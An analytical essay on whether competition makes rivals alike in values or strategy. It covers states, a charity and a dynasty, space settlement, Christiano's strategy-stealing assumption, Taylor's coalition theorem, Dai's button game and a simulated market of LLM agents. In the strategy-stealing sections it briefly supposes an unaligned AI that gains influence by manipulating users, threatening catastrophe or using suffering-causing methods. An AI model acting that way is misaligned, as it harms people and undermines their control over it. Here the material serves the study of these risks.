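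Countries have converged most clearly in their practices, by adopting similar ones over about thirty years, sometimes because lenders required it. Their economic performance diverged for more than a century and then converged slightly for two decades, but that convergence has since stalled for many countries. Takeover has played little part, because a country does not absorb its neighbours' people or replace their governments just by growing faster.

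### Why armies should be alike

States compete by force as well as through trade, and a state that falls behind can disappear. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory on this in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that each state must look after itself because no higher authority protects it. He expected states that ignored a rival's more effective methods to suffer, and others to see this and imitate the methods. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, the other major powers copied its system of professional staff officers.

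Waltz himself compared states with firms, but he noted that few states die while many firms do. In a bet on who would still exist in a hundred years, he would choose states, perhaps even Uganda, over companies such as Ford and IBM. On his account, states must become alike mostly by adoption, since too few die for takeover to make them alike.

His theory is about the methods states use, and he assumes only that states want at least to survive. The early Soviet government scorned the conventions of diplomacy and called for world revolution, yet by the Genoa conference of 1922 its foreign minister wore formal dress and bargained like everyone else. The Soviets were still communists. In the terms used for principals, their strategy had converged with that of other states, with little or no convergence in values.

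European history offers some support for a harsher process than Waltz described. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Over those four centuries, most of the units disappeared through conquest, inheritance or merger with neighbours rather than reforming themselves into modern states.

### Empires, kings and companies in the Indian Ocean

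J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, doubts that military competition has generally made states alike. *International Order in Diversity* (2015), which he wrote with Andrew Phillips, examines the Indian Ocean after the Portuguese arrived in 1498. The Mughal Empire lived mainly off land taxes and ruled more than 100 million people by 1700. The Portuguese crown held a string of fortified ports. The Dutch and English East India companies belonged to shareholders, but they had armies and warships, signed treaties and governed towns. These very different organizations traded and fought with one another for about two and a half centuries without becoming alike.

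Phillips and Sharman explain this partly by what the rivals wanted. The Europeans cared about ports and sea routes, which the great land empires of Asia mostly neglected. Europeans also usually accepted a subordinate place on land because they were too weak to do otherwise. When the English company went to war with the Mughals in 1686, it lost and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine. The rivals resembled the glucose and acetate specialists in Lenski's flasks, which could coexist because they lived on different food.

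Sharman argues more generally in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that armies need not converge on the best design. Rulers can learn from wars only if they can tell why one side won, but wars are infrequent, every opponent is different, and a victory may be due to allies, disease, money or luck. Selection also works only if states are often destroyed and conditions stay steady, and he thinks that neither was usually true. European expeditions before the late eighteenth century were small, depended on local allies and often lost to Asian and African powers, so there was no proven European model for others to copy. He suspects that many states that later copied Western armies did so to look modern, which is how DiMaggio and Powell explain similarity among organizations.

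This is good evidence that competing polities do not quickly become alike, but weaker evidence that they never do. Waltz's argument concerns states that threaten each other closely, and for much of this period the Mughals hardly needed to notice the Europeans. The balance of power also changed. The English company won control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757, had conquered most of India within a century, and then lost its powers to the British crown in 1858. The mixture that looked stable in 1700 had ended in a takeover by 1900.

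Nearly all the world's land now belongs to sovereign states, with ministries, central banks and armies organized on similar lines. The timing of this convergence fits Waltz's theory poorly, although the similarity itself seems to support it. Dozens of these states took their present form when colonial empires broke up after 1945, by which time conquest had become rare. Many had weak armies and could hardly have survived the competition that Tilly described. They became sovereign states because other governments and the United Nations would recognize nothing else. Military pressure may have produced this form of state in Europe, over centuries and largely by takeover. It then spread to the rest of the world by conquest and later, within a few decades, by adoption, so that governments with very different aims came to run similar ministries.

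## Can a competitor postpone its own goals and still grow as fast as any rival?

Governments with very different aims may run similar ministries, but they still spend revenue on those aims every year, which leaves less to invest in growth. This seems to put any principal with expensive values at a disadvantage. According to the waiting argument, any principal can avoid this disadvantage by growing as fast as possible first and spending on its goals later. If this is right, every competitor could adopt the growth-maximizing strategy and keep its own values.

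Suppose the charity and the dynasty start with equal resources and both earn 5% a year. The dynasty reinvests everything. If the charity spends a fifth of its returns on bed nets each year, it grows at 4% and falls behind. If it postpones that spending and reinvests everything, it keeps pace. The table shows the charity's resources after a century, as multiples of what it started with.

| | Spends a fifth of its returns each year | Waits 100 years |
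|---|---|---|
| Spent on bed nets so far | 12.4 | 0 |
| Remaining resources | 50.5 | 131.5 |
| Share of the combined total | 28% | 50% |

By waiting, the charity can eventually buy more than twice as many nets. Whether it should wait depends on how patient it is. If it values a net next year at 97% of a net this year, a year's delay multiplies the value of its money by 1.05 × 0.97, or about 1.02, so it should wait. If it values next year's net at 94%, the factor is about 0.99, so it should spend now. The argument for waiting therefore applies only to patient principals, whom competition between investors also favours.

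The wait also has to end. If the charity starts spending a fifth of its returns in year 100 and the dynasty goes on reinvesting, the charity's share shrinks from then on, just as it would have without the wait. Against a rival that never stops reinvesting, the charity may never be able to spend without losing share.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* discusses a race with a natural end, which the researcher Carl Shulman described in 2012. Two advanced civilizations begin settling space near each other at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

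Both the Locusts and the Eudaimonians would send self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build more probes from local material and launch them onwards. The Eudaimonians' probes must also carry an instruction to create good lives once the expansion is over. Shulman guesses that this would add perhaps one part in a billion to the enormous amount of software, star maps and technical knowledge that a probe needs anyway. Because the data may weigh far less than the engines, fuel, factory equipment and shielding, he puts the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years, or under four light-days, behind the Locusts after 10 billion light-years. Uneven distances between stars, or a few collisions with meteorites, would matter more.

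These figures are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they contain large errors. A penalty of a billionth would leave the Eudaimonians only 10 light-years behind, the distance to a nearby star. A penalty of 1% would leave them 100 million light-years behind, about a thousand times the width of our galaxy. The argument works only if remembering a goal takes a tiny fraction of the resources that travelling does.

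The answer also depends on the race being finite. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies recede from us, and only those within some billions of light-years are within reach. If there were always more galaxies to reach, even a tiny speed penalty would eventually leave a competitor too far behind. Suppose two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and one is a trillionth slower. They would need to travel 10 trillion light-years, about 1,000 times further than Shulman's probes go, before the slower one fell 10 light-years behind. After a trillion trillion light-years, it would be a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would have surrounded it.

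The limit also determines when the Eudaimonians should stop postponing their own goals. Early on, they would behave as wastefully as the Locusts, even dismantling solar systems to speed up the frontier, if this brought them more resources in the end. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less and less, and they could stop burning resources for it well before the last galaxies were claimed.

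Finally, the probes must still have the original goal when they arrive. If they hop 10 light-years at a time, a journey of 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations. Animals often make errors when copying their genes, but computers can store several copies of a file and compare them. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted per generation, and each probe restores its files to the version that most of its copies share. With three copies, the majority would be wrong roughly 3,000 times over the journey. With 11 copies, the chance of one such failure is less than one in a million.

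This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. Copying also can't repair an instruction that its designers wrote badly, and it doesn't stop a lineage from deliberately changing its goal.

### Does natural selection favour selfishness?

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in 2013. He thinks evolution does not favor the selfish, though many people expect long competition to leave no one else. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and defend himself as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to begin by making people happy while the second expanded unchecked.

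Christiano then has to explain why history looks different. His first reason is that animals don't reason backwards from distant goals. They act on drives such as hunger and lust, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them drives that usually lead to offspring. Organizations have a similar weakness, since those that want expansion for its own sake seem to achieve it more easily than those that want it as a means to another goal.

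His second reason is that people can't copy their values accurately. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff, who bring their own values. If a tenth of the founder's remaining influence disappears with each generation of staff, about 35% is left after ten generations. Even a patient charity might then save for two centuries and hand the money to trustees who want something else.

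Both obstacles would disappear if principals could choose their successors' values, which Christiano thinks machine intelligence may allow. Those who care most about the distant future would then do the most to shape it. Christiano writes, "What natural selection selects for is patience." Neil Crawford quotes and disputes this passage in *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024). Christiano concludes that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present, because most selfish desires concern the near term.

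The last step of the argument is the weakest. A dynasty that wants its bloodline to rule in 10,000 years is as patient as any altruist, so selection for patience favors neither. Christiano's answer relies on his judgement that people's long-term wishes would largely agree after reflection, and he admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

### A frontier without property rights

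The economist Robin Hanson had reached a bleaker conclusion about space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists send seeds from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an unoccupied one from far behind. Colonists vary in their values, colonies are free to act on them, and the process lasts long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

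A colony's expected number of successful offspring is N/A, where N is the number of seeds it has the resources to launch and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. Hanson shows that at the leading edge this ratio must be 1. If it were 2, a colony could give up some of its extra offspring to launch earlier or send its seeds further. A lineage that did so would overtake the old leading edge.

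A colony that diverts even a small share of its resources from expansion eventually falls far behind rivals that don't. Suppose each colony can launch 100 seeds and one in 100 survives. A colony that uses a tenth of its resources to make lives comfortable launches 90, so it leaves 0.9 successors on average. If its descendants do the same, after ten generations they are 35% as numerous as the descendants of a colony that put everything into seeds. After 100 generations, there are fewer than three of them for every 100,000 of the other colony's.

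Hanson concludes that colonists at the edge would come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians spend nothing on comfort while they expand, and launch 100 seeds like everyone else. In the model, their patience is even an advantage, because colonists far from the origin do not discount future returns as long as those returns keep pace with the frontier. Selection acts only on what colonists do, so it cannot favor Locusts over Eudaimonians when both behave the same way at the frontier.

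Hanson expects colonists who have fallen behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and chase the frontier rather than build lasting civilizations. In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), however, he allows that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers at oases far behind the front, because selection against this is weak. Defending an established colony also takes far fewer resources than attacking it, so the first settlers to stay at an oasis usually keep it.

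By his reasoning, a lineage's share of the settled region depends on its share of the frontier multiplied by how often it leaves settlers behind. If two lineages each make up half of the frontier, and one leaves settlers at 10% of its oases and the other at 1%, the first ends up with about 91% of the settled region. A Locust lineage that never stopped would win the race but leave the territory to others. This seems to me the best answer to Hanson's earlier paper, although it depends on his assumption that defence takes few resources. He gives the chapter's assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

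The strength of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on rapid settlement, contrasts Hanson's short hops, which give evolutionary pressure many generations to act, with long-range settlement, which takes few. Over a journey of 10 billion light-years, values could change in a billion generations if each hop is 10 light-years, but in only 100 if each hop is 100 million light-years.

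A government might prevent the race altogether, but only if it acts early. While the economy near Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions could overtake anyone who breaks the rules, but they could not once that growth slows. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson said that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving the interiors largely untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model.

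Hanson, in *On Evolved Values*, has since argued that with enough further evolution our descendants will simply want more descendants, and will know that they do. He reasons that a single abstract goal guides a creature better through varied environments than a jumble of desires. If that is right, competition would eventually change values as well as strategies. The only way he sees to avoid this is for a strong civilization-wide government to stop evolution, which he thinks would risk slow decay.

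But a patient Eudaimonian already has an abstract reason to multiply and can calculate the best way to do it as well as anyone. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on goals that keep varying from one generation to the next, while Shulman assumes that they stay fixed. Hanson adds that maximizing reproduction may also serve other values in some equilibria, but he expects these to be hard to maintain. The question remains open. Forethought's recent essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists evolutionary dynamics among the things that might guide the future instead of deliberate choice.

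### Values that rule out the fastest route

Postponing some goals is useless, even if they never change. According to *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, some values suit expansion better than others, so the civilizations that hold the most resources will tend to have those values. Someone who wants to spread for its own sake can start at once, and will colonize more than someone who thinks it wrong to cause "space pollution", for whom expansion is itself the harm.

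This kind of selection could happen within a civilization, as its more expansionist members gain resources, or between civilizations. According to the thesis, much more of it should happen within a civilization, unless some early event permanently fixes that civilization's values. In the thesis, the waiting argument is the main reason to think that both kinds of selection may be weak.

In an example from a reader's comment on the thesis, nobody can develop the most advanced technology without covering half of their planets with computer chips, and one civilization finds this abhorrent. It will refuse, and a civilization without that objection will overtake it. The outcome depends on whether there is only one way to develop the technology. If there are several, the civilization can choose another.

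The idea has also been applied to people who care about suffering, who can't put off every precaution until the expansion is over. If growing fast means using software that suffers, the suffering happens during the growth. They also need to work out how to avoid terrible conflicts before they meet rivals, and to guard their values against corruption that could turn a good goal into a horrible one. A competitor who doesn't mind causing suffering can skip these precautions. If the careful people join a careless project and argue for caution from inside, they slow it down, which gives the others a reason to push them out.

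Caution can slow the charity's growth temporarily or permanently, and the long-run effects are very different. Suppose the charity stops growing for ten years while it works out how to expand safely, then grows at 5% a year like its rival. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 38% over those ten years and then stays there. A rule that lowers its growth every year, even slightly, eventually leaves it with a share close to zero. So it matters whether caution mainly means thinking first or permanently giving something up.

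According to another comment on the thesis, physics may limit the advantage of reckless competitors. If good propulsion lets even a mildly expansionist civilization travel at almost the speed of light, an obsessive one can't go noticeably faster. The thesis leaves open how strong the selection is, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Fanatics can wait too

Crawford attacks the assumption that patient people will mostly have good values. Religious, political and ethnic fanatics also care about the distant future. He uses the replicator equation to model three groups, whose members spread their values at constant rates. Altruists who care about the long term start with 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start with 0.2% and grow at 1.8, and everyone else grows at 1. Solving the equation for those numbers gives the following shares:

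| Time step | Everyone else | Altruists | Fanatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 81.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 19.9% | 44.0% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 17.6% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 5.2% | 94.5% |

The altruists' share rises over the first eight steps and peaks at just over 20%. It then declines because the spread of the fanatics has pushed the population's average rate above 1.5.

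The result depends on the fanatics' faster growth. If both groups grew at 1.5, the altruists would keep their initial five-to-one lead and end with about 83%. Crawford finds it implausible that any fanatical group would permanently grow faster than the altruists. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. Each group averages 0.92 over a full cycle, so altruists who grow steadily at 1.5 overtake them all, even though one fanatical group is always growing faster.

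Crawford worries about fanatics partly because their ideas spread well in times of fear, and partly because they hesitate less. Careful altruists have reason to delay a drastic step because it could go badly wrong, they may have misjudged its effects, and they might change their minds about what is good. Fanatics may also seize power more ruthlessly, while altruists may gain more from compromise and better judgement. He argues that nobody should be confident that the altruists will win, though he doesn't claim that the fanatics will.

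His groups grow mainly by winning converts, whereas the charity and the dynasty compete for resources, and a more exciting creed doesn't earn a higher return on shares. When two principals both reinvest everything, fanaticism helps only if it allows investments or methods that a scrupulous rival refuses.

### Who can actually wait?

When Shulman published his argument, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could control a large part of the final resources, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it.

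Human institutions are more like the person than the probe. If the dynasty plans to save for a century and hands its fortune over four times, with a one-in-five chance each time that the heirs start spending, the plan has about a 41% chance of surviving. Law can also get in the way, since American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would use up the charity's whole return in the example. Agents who do exactly what they are asked would keep the heirs from spending the fortune early, provided that the heirs could not change the instructions, but the payout rule would still apply.

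A principal with perfect self-control still has to want something that will keep:

| What the principal wants | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As many good lives as possible, whenever they are lived | Yes | Resources are as useful later, and there will be more of them |
| Good lives for people alive today | No | They will have died |
| Never to cause suffering, or never to spoil other planets | No | Growth itself may break the rule |
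| To keep a particular estate | Only if the estate grows as fast as other investments | Selling it would defeat the purpose |
| Secure borders | Only in part | A state needs some defence every year, but so do its rivals |

The charity could belong in either of the first two rows. If it values saving a child in a hundred years as much as saving a child now, it can reinvest everything, though if malaria has disappeared by then, its trustees will have to find another use for the money. If it cares about the children who have malaria today, it must spend now, and its share of the world's resources will shrink.

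## Can any way of gaining influence be copied by a rival with other values?

A charity that reinvests everything can match the dynasty's saving. But the dynasty might also gain influence by forming alliances, winning converts, making threats or rushing out a dangerous technology, and it is less obvious that the charity can match these. The claim that the charity can match them too is called strategy-stealing, after an argument about board games.

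### The argument in Hex

In the game of Hex, two players take turns colouring the cells of a board made of hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top to the bottom, and Blue by connecting the left side to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so a draw is impossible.

The mathematician John Nash showed that the first player can always win at Hex. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then colour any cell, ignore it, and follow that strategy himself. If the strategy called for the cell he had already coloured, he could colour any other cell instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. As *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) explains, the proof works because the game is symmetric and an extra cell never hurts the player who owns it.

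The proof doesn't show what the winning strategy is. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved that finding a good first move is PSPACE-hard for a general class of symmetric games that includes Hex, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for large games. They also describe a simpler case, in which a player chooses a side before the game begins. One side must be at least as good as the other, so the right choice leaves him at no disadvantage, but in a complicated position he may have no idea which side to take. Similarly, a charity might have a strategy as good as the dynasty's and never find it.

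### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies the idea to influence over the long-run future. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls the other 1%. We might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like.

This would follow from Christiano's assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. He includes this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. For two principals with faithful agents, the assumption means that whatever the dynasty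 does to gain influence, a charity of the same size can do something equivalent and choose later how to use that influence.

Making money is the easiest strategy to copy. The charity's AI can trade exactly as the dynasty's does and keep the profits for the charity. Working mainly with people who share your values is harder to copy. If 30% of the population shares the dynasty's values and 3% shares the charity's, the dynasty has ten times as many potential allies. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. Christiano's other difficult case is a parliament whose obscure rules favour some values over others. The losing side may have no equivalent move except to help set up a different parliament.

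In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that an unaligned AI might follow a plan that its rivals can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the humans' AI would not literally copy the plan but would use whatever procedure the other AI had used to find it, just as the first player in Hex uses a strategy that the second player could have used. This makes strategy-stealing less demanding than convergence by adoption, in which a competitor has to notice that a rival's method works.

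Dai still objected that an AI with a definite goal can work backwards from it, but an AI that serves undecided humans has no such goal. Christiano answered that the assumption is precisely that good plans for particular long-run goals can be translated into plans for gaining flexible influence. He later added that if the users expect their rivals' resources to prove more useful, their AI would serve them best by doing what the rivals do. Dai replied that knowing this may not help, just as a human playing chess against a superhuman program may see that it is taking better positions but can't match it unless he hands all his moves to a program of his own.

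### Taylor's theorem

The 99% figure comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a result of this kind for a simplified world. Each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. The shares can also depend on a fact that nobody knows, such as where the richest resources are.

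Suppose 75 of 100 players form one coalition and the other 25 form another. If the majority knows the minority's strategy, it can split into three groups of 25 that each follow that strategy independently. By symmetry, all four groups expect the same share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the majority expects 75% of the prize. More generally, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, for any whole number k above 1. The majority doesn't need to be better at keeping secrets, because each group only has to coordinate within itself.

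Taylor's theorem guarantees the majority less when it can't be divided evenly into groups the size of the minority. Suppose five players each start with a dollar and choose red or blue. If both colours are chosen, everyone who chose the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the less common one split the money. Two players form a team and choose one colour each. If the other three all choose blue, the team gains $4 on red and loses $1 on blue. If the three split two to one, the team gains $1.50 and loses $1. Either way the three lose money overall, even though they are the majority and know what the team is doing. They started with 60% of the money and end with at most 50%, which is all that the theorem guarantees them. Two of them can copy the team, but the third then always ends up on the more common colour and loses his dollar.

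Smaller coalitions have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, every player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, an outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any particular share to a principal with 40% of the world's resources.

Taylor also points out that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's position. A landlocked state can't copy a coastal rival by building harbours. It would have to work out what the rival would have done in its position, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to do this. Her model also leaves out wars that destroy part of what is being fought over, because the shares always add up to 1.

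### Which values would gain if the assumption fails?

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The first, which he considers the most important, is that people might be able to build very capable AI but not AI that does what they want. If every capable AI ended up wanting to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everybody else. Faithful agents remove this problem, but a milder version could remain if they serve some goals better than others. An AI that has to maximize the number of trees in a forest can check its progress by counting them, but it has no such check when the goal is to make a town a good place to live.

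Institutions could cause the same kind of bias. If large organizations work best when they pursue something like short-term sales figures, people whose goals fit such measures will get more out of those organizations. Christiano is less worried about this because most of a company's power comes from its employees and shareholders, who mainly use the company to earn wages and dividends, and because bureaucracies are poor at defending themselves.

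Simple goals may also be easier to combine. Ten dynasties that each want to own as much land as possible could merge their fortunes and agree on a formula for dividing the land. Ten charities with subtler aims might never agree on how to run a joint fund. Christiano suggests that they could hold a lottery instead. If each has 1% of the world's resources, the winner gets 10% and each charity's expected share is still 1%. They could also divide the proceeds equally and negotiate later about how to use them. He thinks such arrangements would keep the problem small, especially among people who trust one another.

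Two of Christiano's cases concern values that depend on living people. An AI instructed to do whatever a particular person wants needs that person, whereas a desire for paperclips can be stored in a file. An opponent who wants only paperclips could therefore gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. The opponent could also manipulate the person, which may be harder to defend against, since people give up much more by not talking to others than by avoiding physical danger. But Christiano notes that the opponent could instead be the more vulnerable side, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

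This advantage would be smaller between two human principals, since both have bodies and can be fooled. It would still favour a charity whose charter fixes its purpose over a dynasty whose agents ask the head of the family what to do each year, because a rival who deceives the head changes what even faithful agents do.

Persuasion can also favour some values more directly. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of something subtler. Supporters of the simple ideology can then gain influence by winning converts more easily than supporters of the subtler view. Christiano expects this to matter more than the manipulation of individual users, partly because it doesn't require powerful AI.

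Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes about our century had no reliable way to bring them about, but one who wanted later generations to decide for themselves only had to wait. This favours principals who are content to let their successors choose. Christiano worries much less about this change than about other changes in values, because he thinks later generations have a good claim to decide, and because handing decisions to them may become optional once machines make most decisions.

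Groups with the least to lose benefit most from making threats. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't usefully copy this threat, because it would mostly be threatening its own future. Christiano says he could imagine this being "a big deal".

Recklessness works similarly. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise adds one percentage point to its user's share of the future. Using it would raise the expected share of a group with 1% to 1.8%, but lower that of a group with 50% to 45.9%. Only the smaller group benefits from the gamble, even if both have the same values. A group that doesn't mind extinction would take the gamble however large its share. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because he thinks it is far easier to cause extinction on purpose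 than by accident. When Dai pointed out that some people might want to end all life, for example to end suffering, Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

Principals also care about things other than influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests everything in the future, and humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI has about 9% of the total invested. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which the majority could take back by taxing savers. The advantage is one-time only if people leave their tenth invested, because if they keep drawing on it, their share will keep shrinking, as the charity's did when it spent a fifth of its returns every year. Dai objects that even a one-time loss could be large, if people would on reflection have wanted to invest much more.

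Scruples about methods have the same effect, and Dai suggested that an AI might use methods that cause suffering so that its rivals would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. His one remaining possible exception is that much of our influence might come through simulations of civilizations like ours, and he doesn't see which values that would favour.

### A game in which the considerate player surrenders

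Dai later devised a small game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even if the players care only about outcomes. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if A wins and 2 if B wins. B gets 3 if B wins and nothing if A wins. If neither wins, both get nothing.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses the button, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

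If A passes, B expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, so B will press. A can foresee this, and so expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. A expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and gets 2 by surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without anyone pressing the button.

We can use the same method to see what happens if we change the players' attitudes. When the other player wins, a considerate player gets 2 and an uncompromising player gets nothing.

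| Player A (moves first) | Player B | What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | Uncompromising | A surrenders | 2 | 3 |
| Uncompromising | Considerate | A presses | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Considerate | Considerate | Both pass | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Uncompromising | Uncompromising | A presses | 1.8 | 0 |

Whenever the attitudes differ, the uncompromising player does better. The considerate player has the same button, but using it as the rival does would make things worse by the considerate player's own standards. Faithful agents would not help, because an agent that wants exactly what A wants will also surrender. Surrendering does not always prevent a disaster, either. In the second row, the uncompromising player moves first and presses the button, with a 40% chance that everyone loses.

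The result depends on the numbers. If the button worked 70% of the time, pressing it would have an expected value of 2.1 to A, so A would press it. A would also press it if a victory for B were worth less than 1.8 to A. But the same situation is easy to see in a race between two states to deploy a dangerous technology, where the state that would rather lose than risk a catastrophe is more likely to drop out.

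### Does the prize stay the same size?

Dai explains that Taylor's theorem requires a fixed prize, while Dai's players can destroy theirs. He was puzzled that AI safety researchers rely on the idea so much when technological races are obviously not contests over a fixed total.

One researcher replied that if people manage to make AI systems do what they want, those who care mainly about the distant future will compete for a nearly fixed amount of resources, since the number of stars doesn't depend on who gets them. Dai countered that rivals could waste much of those resources fighting over them, as in Hanson's model of colonists who use up resources to stay at the frontier. He gave the example of two players who each own half of a galaxy and can use up some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which is divided in proportion to the effort each puts in.

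If x and y are the amounts that the two players use up, the first player ends up with:

0.5 − x + x / (x + y)

The first player gains from extra effort until y / (x + y)² falls to 1. The same is true for the second player with x and y swapped, so both stop at an effort of 0.25. They split the second galaxy equally and end up with 0.75 each, although each could have had a whole galaxy if neither had competed.

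The waste alone does not favour either side. But suppose one player values the rival's resources two-thirds as much as its own, as player A does in the button game. It uses up about 0.06, while the rival uses up about 0.19. The considerate player gets a quarter of the second galaxy and ends up with 39% of everything that remains. Caring about the rival's resources is therefore enough to lose share, even when neither player threatens the other or gambles with extinction.

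How much this matters depends on whether extra effort wins more territory. The researcher guessed that a tiny fraction of available resources would be enough to send huge numbers of probes at almost the maximum speed, so using more would be pointless. Dai thought a player could still gain by sending more ships instead of faster ones. Neither had worked out the physics in detail, and the researcher said their own view might be "totally wrong".

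Others defended strategy-stealing as a starting point. They argued that researchers who mention it are usually looking for specific reasons why it fails and trying to judge how large each effect is. They also argued that only a few of Christiano's eleven cases depend on the size of the prize.

### Which differences in values can last?

The argument is strongest for principals who disagree only about what they will eventually do with their resources. If the dynasty wants palaces in 500 years and the charity wants hospitals, each can still trade, invent, recruit and lobby just as the other does, so their strategies can converge.

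Other values, such as how much a principal minds a catastrophe, a rival's defeat or harm done along the way, determine which strategies it is willing to use. If two principals differ in these values, either they behave differently and the more ruthless one may gain share, or they behave alike because the scrupulous one has given up its scruples. Competition can therefore make the survivors more alike in how they treat one another, even if their purposes remain as varied as before.

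*The strategy-stealing assumption* ends with Christiano's judgement that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that we can basically act as if it were. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers gave a probability that he was right. The median was 28%, and only four went above 50%. Forum voters are not a representative sample, but these had thought about the question more than most people. One commentator accepted most of the reasons on Christiano's list but still concluded that the assumption is more or less false.

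Principals can also try to ban a method instead of copying it. Christiano expects that a large majority would stop a minority from releasing a plague or threatening to destroy the world. If the majority can enforce such a ban, it doesn't have to become ruthless to keep its share. A scrupulous principal with only a few percent of the world's resources can't enforce a ban alone, so its share may depend on whether the majority bans the methods it refuses to use.

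## Does delegating decisions to AI make competitors more alike?

In the earlier examples, people did the copying, often slowly. Nine years after consultants showed some Indian weaving mills how to cut defects, the new practices had hardly spread to rival firms. If the charity hands its investments to an AI agent, the agent might notice that the dynasty's fund is doing better and copy its method the same day. Copying that fast would make competitors more alike. But AI could also preserve whatever differences remained, by letting principals fix their goals so firmly that no successor drifts away from them, which no family, charity or government has managed.

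### Copying the agent that makes money

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents that all ran on the same large language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing written instructions each agent follows. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every arithmetic problem it answered. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token (a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, the model reworded the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents and gave it to a new agent. In a comparison group without money, the simulation removed two random agents each round.

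To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the first market and write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent would have lost about 210 units a round in either market and gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
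|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

No run with token charges ended higher than any run with fines on either measure. The market's rule therefore determined the outcome in every replay. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the comparison group.

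The prompts converged by takeover, but the principals behind such agents would converge by adoption. If the charity's agent goes bankrupt, the charity loses the agent's stake and can replace the agent with a copy of the dynasty's, but it still wants to prevent malaria. Pilgrim and colleagues intended their rule to capture this process of trying agents, dropping those that fail and copying those that succeed.

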